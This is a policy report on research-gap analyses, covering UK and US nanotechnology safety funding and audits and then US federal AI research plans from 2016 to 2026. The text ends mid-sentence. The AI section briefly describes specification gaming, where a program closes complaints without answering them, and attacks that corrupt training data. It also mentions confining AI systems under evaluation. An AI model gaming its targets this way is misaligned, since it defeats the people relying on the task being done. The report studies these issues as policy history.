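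Ministers did announce that departments and agencies would have funded around £10 million of environmental, health and safety research between 2005 and 2008. The exact total, £10.136 million, averages more than £3 million a year, over half the amount the academies wanted, but £6.2 million of it was again for measurement, including a forecast £2.6 million. The remaining £3.9 million averages about £1.3 million a year, and the largest sums in it were about £1.6 million from the Health and Safety Executive and £1.5 million from Defra.

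| Research covered | Period | Total | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme the academies recommended | Ten years | £50–60 million | £5–6 million |
| Toxicology, health and environment, all government funders | Five years to 2006 | About £3 million | £0.6 million |
| Safety research other than measurement, departments and agencies only | 2005–2008 | About £3.9 million | £1.3 million |

The yearly average therefore roughly doubled, but it was still about a quarter of the recommended level. The last two rows of the table cover overlapping periods and slightly different funding. The government's total excludes research council grants, so the real figure for the later period was somewhat higher than £1.3 million.

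The government also defended its spending on measurement. The council had thought industry would now pay for most further measurement work, so public money should go to toxicology. The task forces disagreed. A toxicologist needs to know what dose an animal or cell received, and for nanoparticles the dose may depend on surface area as well as mass. Researchers lacked good ways to measure it, and could not easily tell manufactured particles from the similar-sized ones in traffic fumes. A Swiss review had also questioned the value of some existing toxicity studies, because the researchers had used high concentrations or had not properly described their samples. These are good reasons to fund measurement, but they do not explain why the toxicology budget had to stay so small.

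Some funding did go where the council wanted. The Department of Health committed £1.25 million over five years, though it still considered the subject outside its usual work. The government accepted a proposal for a national centre on inhaled nanoparticles. In March 2007, the month of the audit, the Medical Research Council invited proposals that matched the coordination group's objectives. Its reviewers would still choose among the proposals they received, but scientists at least knew there was demand for this research.

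### The Environmental Nanoscience Initiative

The clearest example of directed funding, the Environmental Nanoscience Initiative, began before the audit. The Natural Environment Research Council, Defra and the Environment Agency, which regulates pollution, set it up in May 2006 to study what manufactured nanoparticles do outside the laboratory. They were responding to the 2004 review and the research objectives that followed. The academies welcomed the initiative in October 2006 but thought its funding inadequate.

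The first call offered small exploratory grants and drew 37 proposals from across the country, of which the funders chose ten. If they spent the whole £500,000 that the council reported, the average grant was about £50,000. A second call, in May 2007, covered the effects on microbes in water, soil and sediment. It drew 23 expressions of interest and led to seven awards. Few people had been working in the field, so the response is fairly good evidence that setting money aside would attract researchers.

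The early results were useful but did not settle whether nanoparticles were safe. The Environmental Nanoscience Initiative's 2009 brochure *Small World* describes several of the studies. A team from King's College London and other institutions found that the surface of oxide nanoparticles controls how they clump in waste water. The clumping determines whether a treatment plant traps the particles in sludge or releases them with the treated water, so manufacturers might be able to design particles that treatment plants catch. Researchers at Birmingham found that many metal particles clogged the pores of rocks and hardly moved, though a small proportion might travel much further. Other groups found that nanoparticles sometimes increased the uptake or toxicity of existing pollutants and sometimes reduced it.

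In March 2009 the Natural Environment Research Council opened a national facility at Birmingham for analysing nanoparticles, so that toxicity researchers could find out exactly what they were testing. A month later, the initiative's funders, now including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, launched a £6 million call with the US Environmental Protection Agency. The United States had its own risk-research strategy by then. Britain paid half, and its £3 million equalled what the government had spent on the toxicology and the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials in the five years before the audit. That was about six or seven months of the spending the academies had recommended. The call covered environmental effects and left most questions about human health to other funders.

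### Whether the gap closed

By 2010 the gap had narrowed but not closed. The 2004 review did move some money toward safety-relevant research, since without it there would probably have been no list of 19 objectives and no Environmental Nanoscience Initiative. But the government never adopted the figure of £5–6 million a year, and the available totals remain well below it.

The government's own consultation supports this judgement. Between July and October 2009 it invited views on a new national strategy, and 41 organisations and individuals responded. Its summary of their evidence, the UK Government's *Nanotechnologies* (2010), lists among the country's weaknesses that public research on environmental, health and safety effects was "not directed or fully-funded". It calls progress towards the objectives patchy and adds that some of the necessary research did not suit responsive-mode funding.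 The council had made the same point nearly three years earlier.

Many respondents would have benefited from a larger budget, so their complaints are not strong evidence of how large the shortfall was. The research councils' joint response carries more weight, because the councils ran the grants the government had relied on. They complained that the funding was too small for such a complex task and that there was no "single body with sufficient clout" to take it on.

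By then the research councils had tried a middle course. For each of their Grand Challenges, they chose a large problem, such as cheap solar energy, and asked applicants to consider possible risks early. Most respondents liked this, but several said the proposals concentrated on scientific innovation and too few dealt with safety. Mark Gee of the National Physical Laboratory, which specialises in measurement, wanted regulators and the coordination group to commission the missing studies themselves.

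The consultation summary also warns that Britain was short of toxicologists, which could limit its ability to regulate products containing nanomaterials. The academies had wanted their centre to train them.

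## US nanotechnology: a gap analysis judged by outside reviewers

In fiscal 2006, 13 US federal agencies spent about $1.3 billion on nanotechnology. The officials who dealt with its risks met in the Nanotechnology Environmental and Health Implications Working Group, part of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which 16 research and regulatory agencies had joined by early 2008. The working group had no more control over budgets than Britain's coordination group did, and it couldn't tell any agency what to fund. It could only publish a gap analysis and leave the agencies to decide whether to act on it.

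Few other gap analyses have had such close outside scrutiny as the US nanotechnology one. The Government Accountability Office and a committee of the National Research Council both published assessments of it in 2008, and the GAO reexamined the spending figures in 2012.

### From 75 needs to 246 projects

In September 2006 the working group published 75 research needs in five categories: measuring nanomaterials, their effects on human health, their effects on the environment, how people and the environment come into contact with them, and how to manage the risks. In August 2007 it cut the list to 25 priorities, five in each category, and invited public comment. The top priority in the measurement category was developing a way to detect nanomaterials in living tissue, the environment and workplaces.

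The working group then needed to know what the agencies were already doing. The White House budget office asked them to list the projects they had funded in fiscal 2006 related to the needs, and seven agencies named 246 projects worth $68 million. Five task forces of agency specialists, one for each category, matched projects to needs, added up the money and looked for weaknesses. They also considered how many kinds of nanomaterial the projects covered and whether companies were likely to sell those materials, then drew up timelines showing which research should come first.

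In February 2008, the working group published the results in the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Strategy for Nanotechnology-Related Environmental, Health, and Safety Research*. The group concluded that the government was supporting more risk research than anyone had previously identified, and that this research was "well-distributed across key priority areas". It named agencies to coordinate each category, such as NIH for human health.

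The working group also wrote that gaps in the research regulators needed "should not be addressed at the cost of broad-based fundamental research", because that would undercut the whole nanotechnology initiative. Fundamental research took the largest share of the budget, so if agencies couldn't draw on it, they would have to fill most gaps with new money, which the working group couldn't provide.

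### Why the comparison hid gaps

Most of the 246 projects were not mainly about risk. The working group acknowledged that it had included the development of instruments for measuring nanomaterials and the toxicity testing of new medical treatments, both of which had other aims. Both can help people who study risk. But the working group counted even a microscope built for physicists towards the $68 million, though it does not show whether a particle harms the lungs.

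At about the same time, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, was examining a shorter list of 119 projects that five agencies had reported in fiscal 2006 as mainly about the risks of nanotechnology. In *Nanotechnology* (2008), GAO agreed that 97 of them fit that description and sorted those into the working group's categories. GAO started from a different list, so its figures do not test the 246 projects one by one, but the results for the two lists differ sharply.

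| Research category | Projects counted by the working group | Spending on those projects | Projects GAO accepted as mainly about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring nanomaterials | 78 | $26.6 million | 11 |
| Human health | 100 | $24.1 million | 43 |
| Environment | 49 | $12.7 million | 25 |
| Contact with people and the environment | 5 | $1.1 million | 5 |
| Managing the risks | 14 | $3.3 million | 13 |

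GAO found only 11 measurement projects that were mainly about risk, although measurement appears to be the best-funded category in the working group's figures. None dealt with certified reference materials, the standard samples laboratories use to check that they are testing the same thing. Six of the 25 priorities had no project on GAO's list. None of the listed projects focused on which groups of people were exposed to nanomaterials, how much the general public was exposed through industry and consumer products, or whether exposed people were healthy.

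Even the working group's own figures showed gaps. It found only five projects on exposure, worth less than 2 per cent of the $68 million, although the president's science advisers had said in 2005 that workplace exposure should have the highest priority. That makes it hard to describe the funding as well distributed.

The working group also measured research activity when it needed to measure knowledge. Ten projects may leave a question unanswered if they all use the same material or poor methods, and a question with no current projects may already have an answer. The working group acknowledged that it had listed planned research, not results, and had left out work by companies and other countries. In 2009 the Institute of Occupational Medicine used a stronger method. It appraised the evidence from more than 260 finished or nearly finished projects worldwide and identified 71 gaps, according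 to the National Research Council's *A Research Strategy for Environmental, Health, and Safety Aspects of Engineered Nanomaterials* (2012).

Finally, the agencies were judging their own portfolios. Many of the programme managers in the working group also chose which grants to fund, so they had a reason to think their projects useful.

The agencies could not have chosen their fiscal 2006 projects in response to the working group's first list, because it was published ten days before that fiscal year ended. The six empty priorities therefore describe a starting point and do not show that anyone had ignored the list. But the working group had made that starting point look better than it was.

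### Five counts of one year's spending

The agencies' annual budget reports used a narrower definition of risk research than the 2008 strategy did. Under environmental, health and safety (EHS) research, they were supposed to include only projects whose primary purpose was to understand and address the risks of nanotechnology. For fiscal 2006 the agencies reported $37.7 million of EHS research, or 3 per cent of the $1.3 billion total.

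GAO's auditors read the abstracts or grant applications for the 119 projects behind most of that figure and discussed the doubtful ones with the agencies. They decided that 22 did not primarily study the risks of nanotechnology. Many of these used nanotechnology to clean polluted soil, filter water or detect hazards. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded 20 of the 22, and the federal institute for workplace safety funded the other two, including work on sensors for toxic gases. Removing about 20 per cent from the reported total leaves roughly $30 million, or 2.3 per cent of the nanotechnology budget.

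The auditors attributed these errors to the reporting system. Until 2004, agencies could report such work under a heading for environmental improvement. In 2005 the initiative adopted new headings and dropped that one while many of the projects were still running, so staff put them under EHS research because no other heading fitted better. Agencies also had no guidance on how to divide a project that belonged under two headings. This explanation seems more likely than a deliberate attempt to inflate the figures, although the errors did make the agencies look better.

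The totals also omitted 15 studies of possible health risks that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) paid for from its operating funds between 2004 and 2007, including one on whether titanium dioxide particles in sunscreen pass through the skin. NIH did not count research on drug delivery, although that research produced information on how toxic the materials were.

Andrew Maynard applied a stricter test. He was chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group in Washington, and had helped to lead the working group when he was a government scientist. Maynard (2008), in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, told a House committee that only 62 of the 246 projects were highly relevant to risk, and he called the $68 million figure "highly misleading". Those 62 projects had cost about $13 million, and adding the projects he considered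 substantially relevant raised his total to $28.9 million. His categories depend on judgements about project abstracts, and a looser standard of relevance would give a larger sum.

| Who counted | What they counted | Spending in fiscal 2006 | Share of $1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working group | All 246 projects | $68 million | 5.2% |
| Agencies, in budget reports | Projects they considered mainly about risk | $37.7 million | 2.9% |
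| GAO | The same, without the 22 projects | About $30 million | 2.3% |
| Maynard | Highly or substantially relevant projects among the 246 | $28.9 million | 2.2% |
| Maynard | Highly relevant projects among the 246 | $12.8 million | 1.0% |

The largest figure is five times the smallest. GAO and Maynard worked from different lists and reached nearly the same total, so about $30 million is probably the best single estimate. The agencies had padded their list of 246 projects but also missed relevant research. Maynard found enough of it elsewhere to raise his total for highly relevant research to $20.4 million.

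### The review of December 2008

The agencies themselves asked the National Research Council to review the strategy. They asked whether it covered the right subjects, whether its priorities and timing were appropriate, how it compared with strategies from other governments and organisations, and whether it properly described collaboration with them. The council's committee, which included Mark Wiesner, an environmental engineer at Duke University, heard from the agencies, industry, insurers and campaigners in March and May 2008.

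The reviewers' findings reached the press on 10 December 2008. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Federal Strategy* concluded that the working group's document should not be considered a strategy for research on the risks. The reviewers thought a strategy needs goals, a plan for reaching them, a cost estimate, and someone to hold responsible if it fails. The working group had listed needs without explaining how to tell when agencies had met them, and it had not estimated the money or trained people required. It had named coordinating agencies, but none could make another agency act.

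The committee blamed this partly on how the agencies had approached the task. It wrote that agencies planning their own research tend to ask what they can do "within our existing capabilities", when they should ask what research they ought to be doing. An agency strong in microscopy, for example, will conclude that the country needs better microscopes. It may well be right, but it has no reason to notice that nobody is measuring what factory workers breathe. The committee thought the agencies had ended up justifying what they were already doing.

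It also questioned details that only specialists would have caught. The working group had called new methods of measuring surface area a critical need but then put off research on alternatives for ten years. It had also scheduled the development of materials for exposure studies before materials for toxicology, without explaining why.

Witnesses from both advocacy groups and industry complained. Carolyn Cairns of Consumers Union described a "laundry list" of projects that agencies had made to look relevant. William Gulledge of the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, also wanted a "top-down" look at nanomaterials, and Terry Medley of DuPont asked who had the authority to change the plan.

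The committee credited the working group with getting 18 agencies to cooperate, which would probably prevent some duplication. Agencies had begun to cite the strategy when inviting research proposals.

GAO had been more favorable nine months earlier, calling the agencies' process for setting priorities "reasonable". The auditors did this work before they had the finished strategy. They found that each agency's priorities matched the working group's, which was to be expected because the agencies had written the working group's priorities. The auditors also said they had not tried to determine whether the priorities reflected a scientific consensus, a question much closer to what the National Research Council's committee examined.

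### Separating promotion from oversight

The committee's boldest suggestion was that outsiders might see a conflict of interest in the structure of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which was responsible both for making the United States competitive in nanotechnology and for ensuring the technology was safe. The warning about fundamental research seemed to confirm the conflict.

The committee cited nuclear power as a precedent. The Atomic Energy Commission had both developed and regulated the technology, and critics and supporters alike objected. In 1974 Congress gave oversight to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moved development elsewhere. The committee wanted Congress and the executive branch to consider the same model. As an interim step, it pointed to a House bill that would have made someone within the initiative accountable for EHS research. The bill did not become law.

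The comparison is looser than the committee suggested, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and the working group had no licensing role. Other agencies already regulated nanotechnology products. The working group lacked a budget, so a separate office with money for risk research would have solved more of its problems than a new regulator.

GAO had discussed a similar idea, a central body that would direct the research and move money between agencies. It thought this would be difficult because more than 20 agencies hold their own research budgets. Officials also told GAO that the existing approach used each agency's expertise. Both are fair points about how hard the change would be, but they don't show whether the existing arrangement was filling the gaps.

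### The agencies' reply

On 5 January 2009 the agencies published an 18-page rebuttal, the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Response to the National Research Council Review* (2009). They welcomed some of the recommendations but said the committee had misunderstood the document's purpose. They called it a "higher-level description" of how agencies were approaching the research, and said each agency would write its own plans and milestones, as budget law required.

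They also listed five factual errors:

- The working group had assessed the state of the science, in its 2006 document, which the committee had also been asked to review.
- It had consulted outsiders, through workshops, a public meeting, two rounds of comment and discussions with the chemical and semiconductor industries.
- It had chosen its priorities before it had the data on the 246 projects, so the projects could not have shaped them.
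- The president's science advisers had reviewed the strategy in July 2008, generally favourably, and the committee had overlooked this.
- The agencies had counted only a small part of the budgets of many medical projects, the part for safety testing.

Several of these points have merit. The committee exaggerated when it wrote that there was "essentially no stakeholder input" from outside the agencies, even if the consultation was thin. The agencies were probably also right about which list came first, but that does not answer the more important criticism that they had used the projects to decide whether the needs were being met.

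Their main defence, that the document was not an implementation plan, is weaker. Near the end of the rebuttal they said it contained "a clear plan of action for implementing the NNI Strategy", and they had titled it a strategy. If it only described existing work, agencies still could not use it to decide which gap to fill first or to work out what that would cost.

The agencies objected, correctly, that structural change was outside the committee's task. As with the molecular manufacturing study, a committee had gone beyond the question it was given. The agencies also pointed out that the committee's wording was confused, since it called the conflict between promoting nanotechnology and studying its risks a "false dichotomy" and then used that conflict as a reason to separate the two. These claims can be reconciled. Safety research helps an industry in the long run, so the aims are compatible,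 but an official who is responsible for both may still neglect one when money is short.

The National Research Council corrected technical errors in the final version of February 2009 but kept its overall conclusions, according to *Nanotechnology-Related Environment, Health, and Safety Research* (Schmidt 2009). Schmidt also quotes a more practical defence from Sally Tinkle, an official at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences who worked on the federal programme. She said agencies had no appropriation specifically for studying the toxicity of nanomaterials and had to fund what they could "under flat budgets with competing research priorities". The committee, on the other side of the argument, made much the same diagnosis.

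### How much spending grew

Reported spending on EHS research rose every year after 2005. Most of the figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology and Environmental, Health, and Safety* (2011), and those for 2005 and 2012 come from the National Research Council.

| Fiscal year | Reported EHS research | Share of nanotechnology budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $34.8 million | – |
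| 2006 | $37.7 million | 2.8% |
| 2007 | $48.3 million | 3.4% |
| 2008 | $67.9 million | 4.4% |
| 2009 | $74.5 million, plus $12 million in stimulus money | 4.4% |
| 2010 | $91.6 million | 5.1% |
| 2011 (request) | $116.9 million | 6.6% |
| 2012 (request) | $123.5 million | – |

The last two figures are the president's requests, not actual agency spending. In January 2011 Congress had still not passed a regular budget for that year.

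GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012) gives a slightly lower figure of $90 million for EHS research in 2010. The whole nanotechnology budget also grew, from about $1.3 billion to $1.9 billion. If EHS research had only kept pace, it would have reached about $55 million. The remaining $35 million or so is a real shift towards safety-relevant research, provided the labels are accurate.

The agencies' reports were no more accurate than before. GAO examined 236 projects that seven agencies had reported as EHS research in 2010 and could not confirm that 43 of them, or 18 per cent, were primarily about the risks. Those 43 accounted for about $15 million. NSF again had the largest share, with 20 projects worth $10 million. Its officials told GAO that they reported any project with some relevance to safety, which was not the official definition. GAO had recommended better guidance for agencies in 2008, and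 the White House science office had generally agreed with its findings, but nobody had issued the guidance by February 2012.

Mislabelling does not explain the growth, however, because about 18 per cent of projects were doubtful in both years. Without the projects GAO considered doubtful, spending still rose from $30.5 million in 2006 to $76 million in 2010. Part of that increase comes from including two more agencies, and about $8 million from stimulus money at NIH, but the remaining rise is substantial.

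The money also went to agencies with health and environmental responsibilities. Between 2006 and 2010, the Environmental Protection Agency's funding for EHS research rose from $3.6 million to $17.6 million, and NIH's rose from $5.6 million to $27.7 million, including its stimulus money. NSF's rose only from $21.1 million to $27.1 million, and its share of the total fell from more than half to less than a third. This was probably the right direction for giving regulators answers they could use.

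Some of the reported growth may still be noise. Agencies sometimes reported the money they were authorised to spend and sometimes the money they had committed, and they did not update the published totals when they found mistakes.

### What else was pushing the money up

The National Research Council's review came too late to explain most of the increase. Spending rose by $30 million between fiscal 2006 and fiscal 2008, which ended more than two months before the review appeared. In February 2008, the month the working group published its strategy, the president asked for $76 million for 2009, and agencies spent close to that. The 2010 budget was the first sent to Congress after the review. Spending rose by about $17 million in 2010, roughly a third of the whole increase since 2006. A new president had taken office by then, so this third is an upper limit on the review's effect.

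The timing makes the working group's own lists a more plausible cause of the rapid growth in funding, since the first came out in 2006, just before the growth began. But the group did not ask for more money. In 2008 it described the balance of funding as adequate for regulators' decisions, so its gap analysis is unlikely to have persuaded anyone to spend more, though it may have helped agencies decide where to spend new money.

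Pressure from outside is a more likely cause. On the day the review came out, the Environmental Defense Fund published a joint statement with the American Chemistry Council, DuPont, BASF, the Natural Resources Defense Council and others, saying they had been urging the government for three years to pay more attention to the risks. Another signatory was the NanoBusiness Alliance, the trade body that had reportedly asked Congress to drop the study of molecular manufacturing. It did not object to studying nanoparticles. Its members were already selling products that contained them, and needed customers and investors to believe they were safe. In a 2006 survey of business leaders in the field, nearly two-thirds said the risks of exposure were unknown.

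An alliance of chemical companies and environmental groups is harder for legislators to dismiss than either alone. Congress had also acted before the review. In language accompanying a December 2007 spending law, it urged the Environmental Protection Agency to hire the National Academies within 90 days to write a research plan for all agencies and monitor how they carried it out. A year later, the coalition complained that this had not happened. The agencies had instead asked the National Research Council to review a plan they had written themselves, a much narrower job.

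Other advisers had also asked for more research, including the National Research Council in its 2006 study. The president's advisers considered the funding appropriate in 2008 but said it should continue to grow. Because so many groups asked for the same thing, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to the result.

### Why Congress did not set a fixed share

Maynard and the NanoBusiness Alliance both thought EHS research should receive about 10 per cent of the nanotechnology budget, twice the share Congress had reserved for ethical, legal and social research on the genome. Maynard wanted a legal minimum, with at least $50 million a year for urgent questions from regulators and industry. The Alliance preferred that a research plan set each agency's amount. The Environmental Defense Fund asked for at least $100 million a year. Ten per cent of the 2010 budget would have been about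 $178 million, nearly double the EHS spending that agencies reported.

The president's advisers opposed both percentages and fixed sums, which they considered arbitrary. Their co-chair, Floyd Kvamme, warned Congress in 2007 that raising a budget too quickly does not produce a matching increase in good research. Toxicologists also needed instruments and basic knowledge that other programmes were still developing. Britain's experience gives their case some support, since it too was short of toxicologists. But agencies could have phased in a fixed share over several years while they trained people.

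The mislabelling raises a more awkward problem for supporters of a set-aside. Under the working group's generous definition, agencies were already spending 5.2 per cent on risk in 2006, so they could have got halfway to a 10 per cent minimum by relabelling existing projects. A fixed share would have needed a strict definition and someone outside the agencies to check the projects. Maynard asked for part of this when he called for public information on every project, including its relevance and funding.

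### More papers, but not always the missing ones

The number of scientific papers on the environmental, health and safety effects of engineered nanomaterials more than quadrupled, from 179 in 2005 to 791 in 2009, while American spending roughly doubled. The paper counts are worldwide, so some of the increase is due to European funders. Papers also take time to appear, and most of those published by 2009 would have come from grants that agencies awarded before the National Research Council's review.

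The agencies did change their approach in some respects. In October 2011, after workshops and consultations, they published a new strategy that took the review into account and offered criteria for deciding which nanomaterials to study first. GAO surveyed outside experts and organisations, and most of the 138 who answered thought the strategy somewhat or very effective at addressing research needs. But GAO also found that the agencies still had no measures of progress or timetable for meeting them, and had not adequately estimated the cost. The committee had made the same complaints in 2008. Each agency also still set its own budget.

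In 2012 another National Research Council committee, with Maynard as a member, published the kind of independent plan that Congress had requested four years earlier. The Environmental Protection Agency had commissioned it. The committee knew of few, if any, authoritative studies of whether funders and researchers had responded to earlier calls for research. It judged from the published literature that experts had understood the main short-term questions for years, but that research had been slow to address them. Researchers had made little progress on what happens when people swallow nanomaterials, and they kept studying simple materials such as metal oxides while developers were moving on to more complex ones, including materials designed to change their behaviour inside the body.

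## US federal plans for AI research, 2016 to 2026

US agencies agree on priorities for AI research but keep their own budgets, much as they did for research on the risks of nanotechnology. The government published national AI research plans in 2016, 2019 and 2023, each with a chapter on safety. The nanotechnology agencies reported what they spent on safety, but the federal budget tables for AI do not include a figure for safety spending.

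### The workshops of 2016

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which coordinates research across the federal government, announced a working group on AI and four public workshops. According to Inside Privacy's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (2016), the topics were law and governance, AI for social good, safety and control, and social and economic effects. OSTP also asked the public for written comments.

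Carnegie Mellon University co-hosted the workshop on safety and control in Pittsburgh on 28 June. *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (Spice, 2016) announced 17 technical experts. The presenters came from defence and intelligence research agencies, the National Science Foundation (NSF), Google, Microsoft, Uber, a car-parts maker and several universities.

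In Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the organisers treated safety mainly as an engineering problem. Their example was a self-driving car that needs to get its driver's attention and hand over control in a construction zone on a rainy night. They wrote that many technical leaders now saw doubts about safety as the main limit on using AI. On this view, safety research would let people use more AI. Like the organisers of Asilomar, they asked how the work could go ahead rather than whether it should. William Scherlis, who organised the event, hoped to achieve safety "without too much compromise to functionality and learning capability".

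People worried about longer-term risks also took part. The university held a smaller technical workshop the day before. The speakers listed in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) include Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, and Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain and now chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei and five colleagues had just published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda for the field.

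OSTP summarized the workshops that October in a report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had sent OSTP a submission, called the report very promising. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes the report's recommendation of "investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed".

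### The first plan

In June 2016 a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, through which federal agencies coordinate their research, ordered a national plan for AI research. The drafters finished it in about four months, and the council published it as *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (National Science and Technology Council, 2016).

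Lynne Parker of NSF and Jason Matheny, director of the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, led the task force that wrote the 2016 plan. The other members came from NASA, NIH, the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and other federal bodies. Because every member came from the federal government, the law requiring balanced advisory committees did not apply. Outsiders contributed through public comments, meetings and published research. The subcommittee had told the task force to concentrate on areas that industry was unlikely to fund. Safety research fits that instruction because a company that pays for it cannot keep most of the benefit.

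The task force called its fourth strategy "Ensure the Safety and Security of AI Systems" and gave four reasons why this would be hard. A system may meet conditions that nobody tested. If it keeps learning after release, its behavior is hard to predict. Its programmed goals may differ from what the programmers intended. People may also use it in unexpected ways.

The drafters wanted more research in five areas: explaining how systems reach their results, building users' trust, testing, security against attacks, and "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". The last area concerned systems that might one day rewrite their own software. The drafters asked for four kinds of work on it:

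- designs that check whether a system still behaves as its makers originally intended
- ways to confine a system while people are evaluating it
- methods by which a system could infer what its users value
- sets of values that a system provably could not alter when it modified itself

The request was detailed for a 2016 government document, and much of it probably came from researchers outside government. The drafters cited a paper on research priorities by Stuart Russell and colleagues, a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from AI, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The workshop probably contributed too, since John Launchbury of DARPA spoke there and also sat on the task force.

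The plan closed with only two recommendations, to develop a framework for carrying it out and to study the AI workforce. Neither set aside money for safety or made an agency responsible for it. At the time, the government was spending about $1.1 billion a year on unclassified AI research.

### What the 2019 and 2023 updates changed

The first Trump administration ordered an update to the plan in August 2018 and asked the public how to revise it. Nearly 50 researchers, professional societies, civil society groups and others replied. Many wanted more work on trustworthy AI, including fairness and transparency, and nobody asked the government to drop any of the seven strategies. The update came out in June 2019 as *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (National Science and Technology Council, 2019).

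The officials kept the paragraph on long-term safety word for word and added material mostly about attacks. By then researchers had shown that an attacker could fool a system with subtly altered inputs, corrupt its training data, or make it reveal information from that data. The officials admitted that solutions "remain elusive" and asked for methods of containing AI systems and for tests that would work on increasingly powerful ones.

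The update also listed programmes that agencies had started since 2016 to support the safety chapter. IARPA had announced two and DARPA one, all dealing with attacks on AI systems. The Department of Transportation had issued guidance on automated vehicles, and the Defense Department had promised to lead in "military ethics and AI safety". No programme on the list dealt with confinement, learning human values or self-modifying systems. Agencies may have funded such work through smaller grants that the officials didn't mention. But the list suggests that agencies took up the parts of the chapter that fitted their own missions, as the nanotechnology agencies had done.

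The Biden administration published its version in May 2023, as the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). Officials again asked for public comments before writing it, and several had worked on the first plan. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, also provided some continuity. He was an invited speaker at the Pittsburgh workshop in 2016, according to Polhemus's *Littman Is An Invited Speaker For The White House's Workshop* (2016). By 2023 he was at NSF and co-chaired the group that coordinated AI research across agencies.

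The 2023 plan defined safety as preventing a system from "producing new harm" and security as monitoring its integrity. The rewritten long-term passage now named "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", meaning AI with broad human-like abilities. It also covered harms that might come from depending on AI in every part of daily life, and "specification gaming", in which a system meets its numerical target without doing the task. For example, a program that earns points for closing customer complaints might close them all without answering them.

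But the 2023 update dropped the heading about value alignment and the four kinds of research. Officials wrote that long-term risks were hard to quantify and needed more research, without saying what that research should be. The update stated the danger more plainly than the 2016 plan had, but gave funders much less to work with. An NSF manager could have turned the 2016 paragraph into a call for proposals fairly easily. The 2023 officials were more specific about nearer-term work, such as using mathematical proof to check safety-critical software, testing systems that have many interacting parts, and giving academics access to large models. Other chapters covered bias, faked images and the effects of AI on workers.

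### Advice for the AI Safety Institute

In November 2023, following an executive order by President Biden, the government set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mainly to evaluate AI models. In September 2024 its leaders and staff attended a session at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to hear from academics and civil society groups. Alondra Nelson, a professor there, and Christine Custis moderated the session. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) lists 15 organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation, the National Fair Housing Alliance, RAND and several universities. The discussion was off the record, so the summary does not show who said what.

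The participants thought discussion of AI safety had concentrated on security. They agreed that security risks could have far-reaching effects, but wanted the institute to also cover harms AI was already causing. Their examples included biased language models and failures in systems that control water supplies. One participant said safety depends on how a model interacts with people and its surroundings, so it is not a property of the model itself. The participants therefore wanted evaluators to study AI where people used it, with help from anthropologists and other social scientists. They also asked the institute to state its mission more clearly and to pay attention to small developers and open-source models as well as the largest companies.

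Like most panels, the participants gave advice that reflected their expertise. The fair housing group was well placed to raise discrimination. Loss of control does not appear in the published recommendations, though someone may have raised it at the meeting. Some suggestions, such as those on supply chains for minerals used in computing, were too broad for one small institute. But the participants made a good point about testing. A model that answers medical questions accurately in a laboratory may still harm patients if a hospital uses it badly, and a test of the model alone will miss that.

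The institute then moved in the opposite direction. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new role was to work with companies on voluntary standards, test for demonstrable national security risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and assess foreign AI systems. A new administration with different aims had taken office in January, so the change is weak evidence about the quality of the 2024 advice.

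CAISI continued to test models. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), a report by the Washington research organisation the Wilson Center, lists CAISI's published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It also lists a preliminary assessment, conducted with Britain's AI Security Institute, of the hacking abilities of a third Chinese model, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use the results.

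### The plans of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the second Trump administration asked for comments on replacing the 2023 plan. It wanted to know how to rewrite the plan so that the United States would be the "unrivaled world leader" in AI, according to *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025) from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. Anyone could reply within 30 days. Respondents could write about safety, but they had to fit it into an answer about leadership, so those worried about loss of control had a reason to argue that safe systems would help the United States lead.

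The administration made much the same argument in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published that July. The plan said that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It recommended that DARPA lead a programme with CAISI and NSF on interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability research tries to work out what is happening inside a model. Control means keeping a system within limits that people set, and robustness means that it still works when conditions change or someone attacks it. The Action Plan also called for a new national research plan, which the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported would give priority to "fundamental advancements" in the same three subjects.

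The passage has more in common with the 2016 Pittsburgh workshop than with the 2023 update. In the passage and at the workshop, the main reason to study safety was that people would not otherwise trust AI with important jobs. This motive may not matter much for interpretability research, because the experiments would be similar under a different one. But a funder with this motive has little reason to study risks that do not discourage people from using AI, such as gradual dependence on it.

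The new research plan does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. On 20 August Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, reported that OSTP still owed an AI plan, though she may have meant a different document. The government did publish other documents about research priorities:

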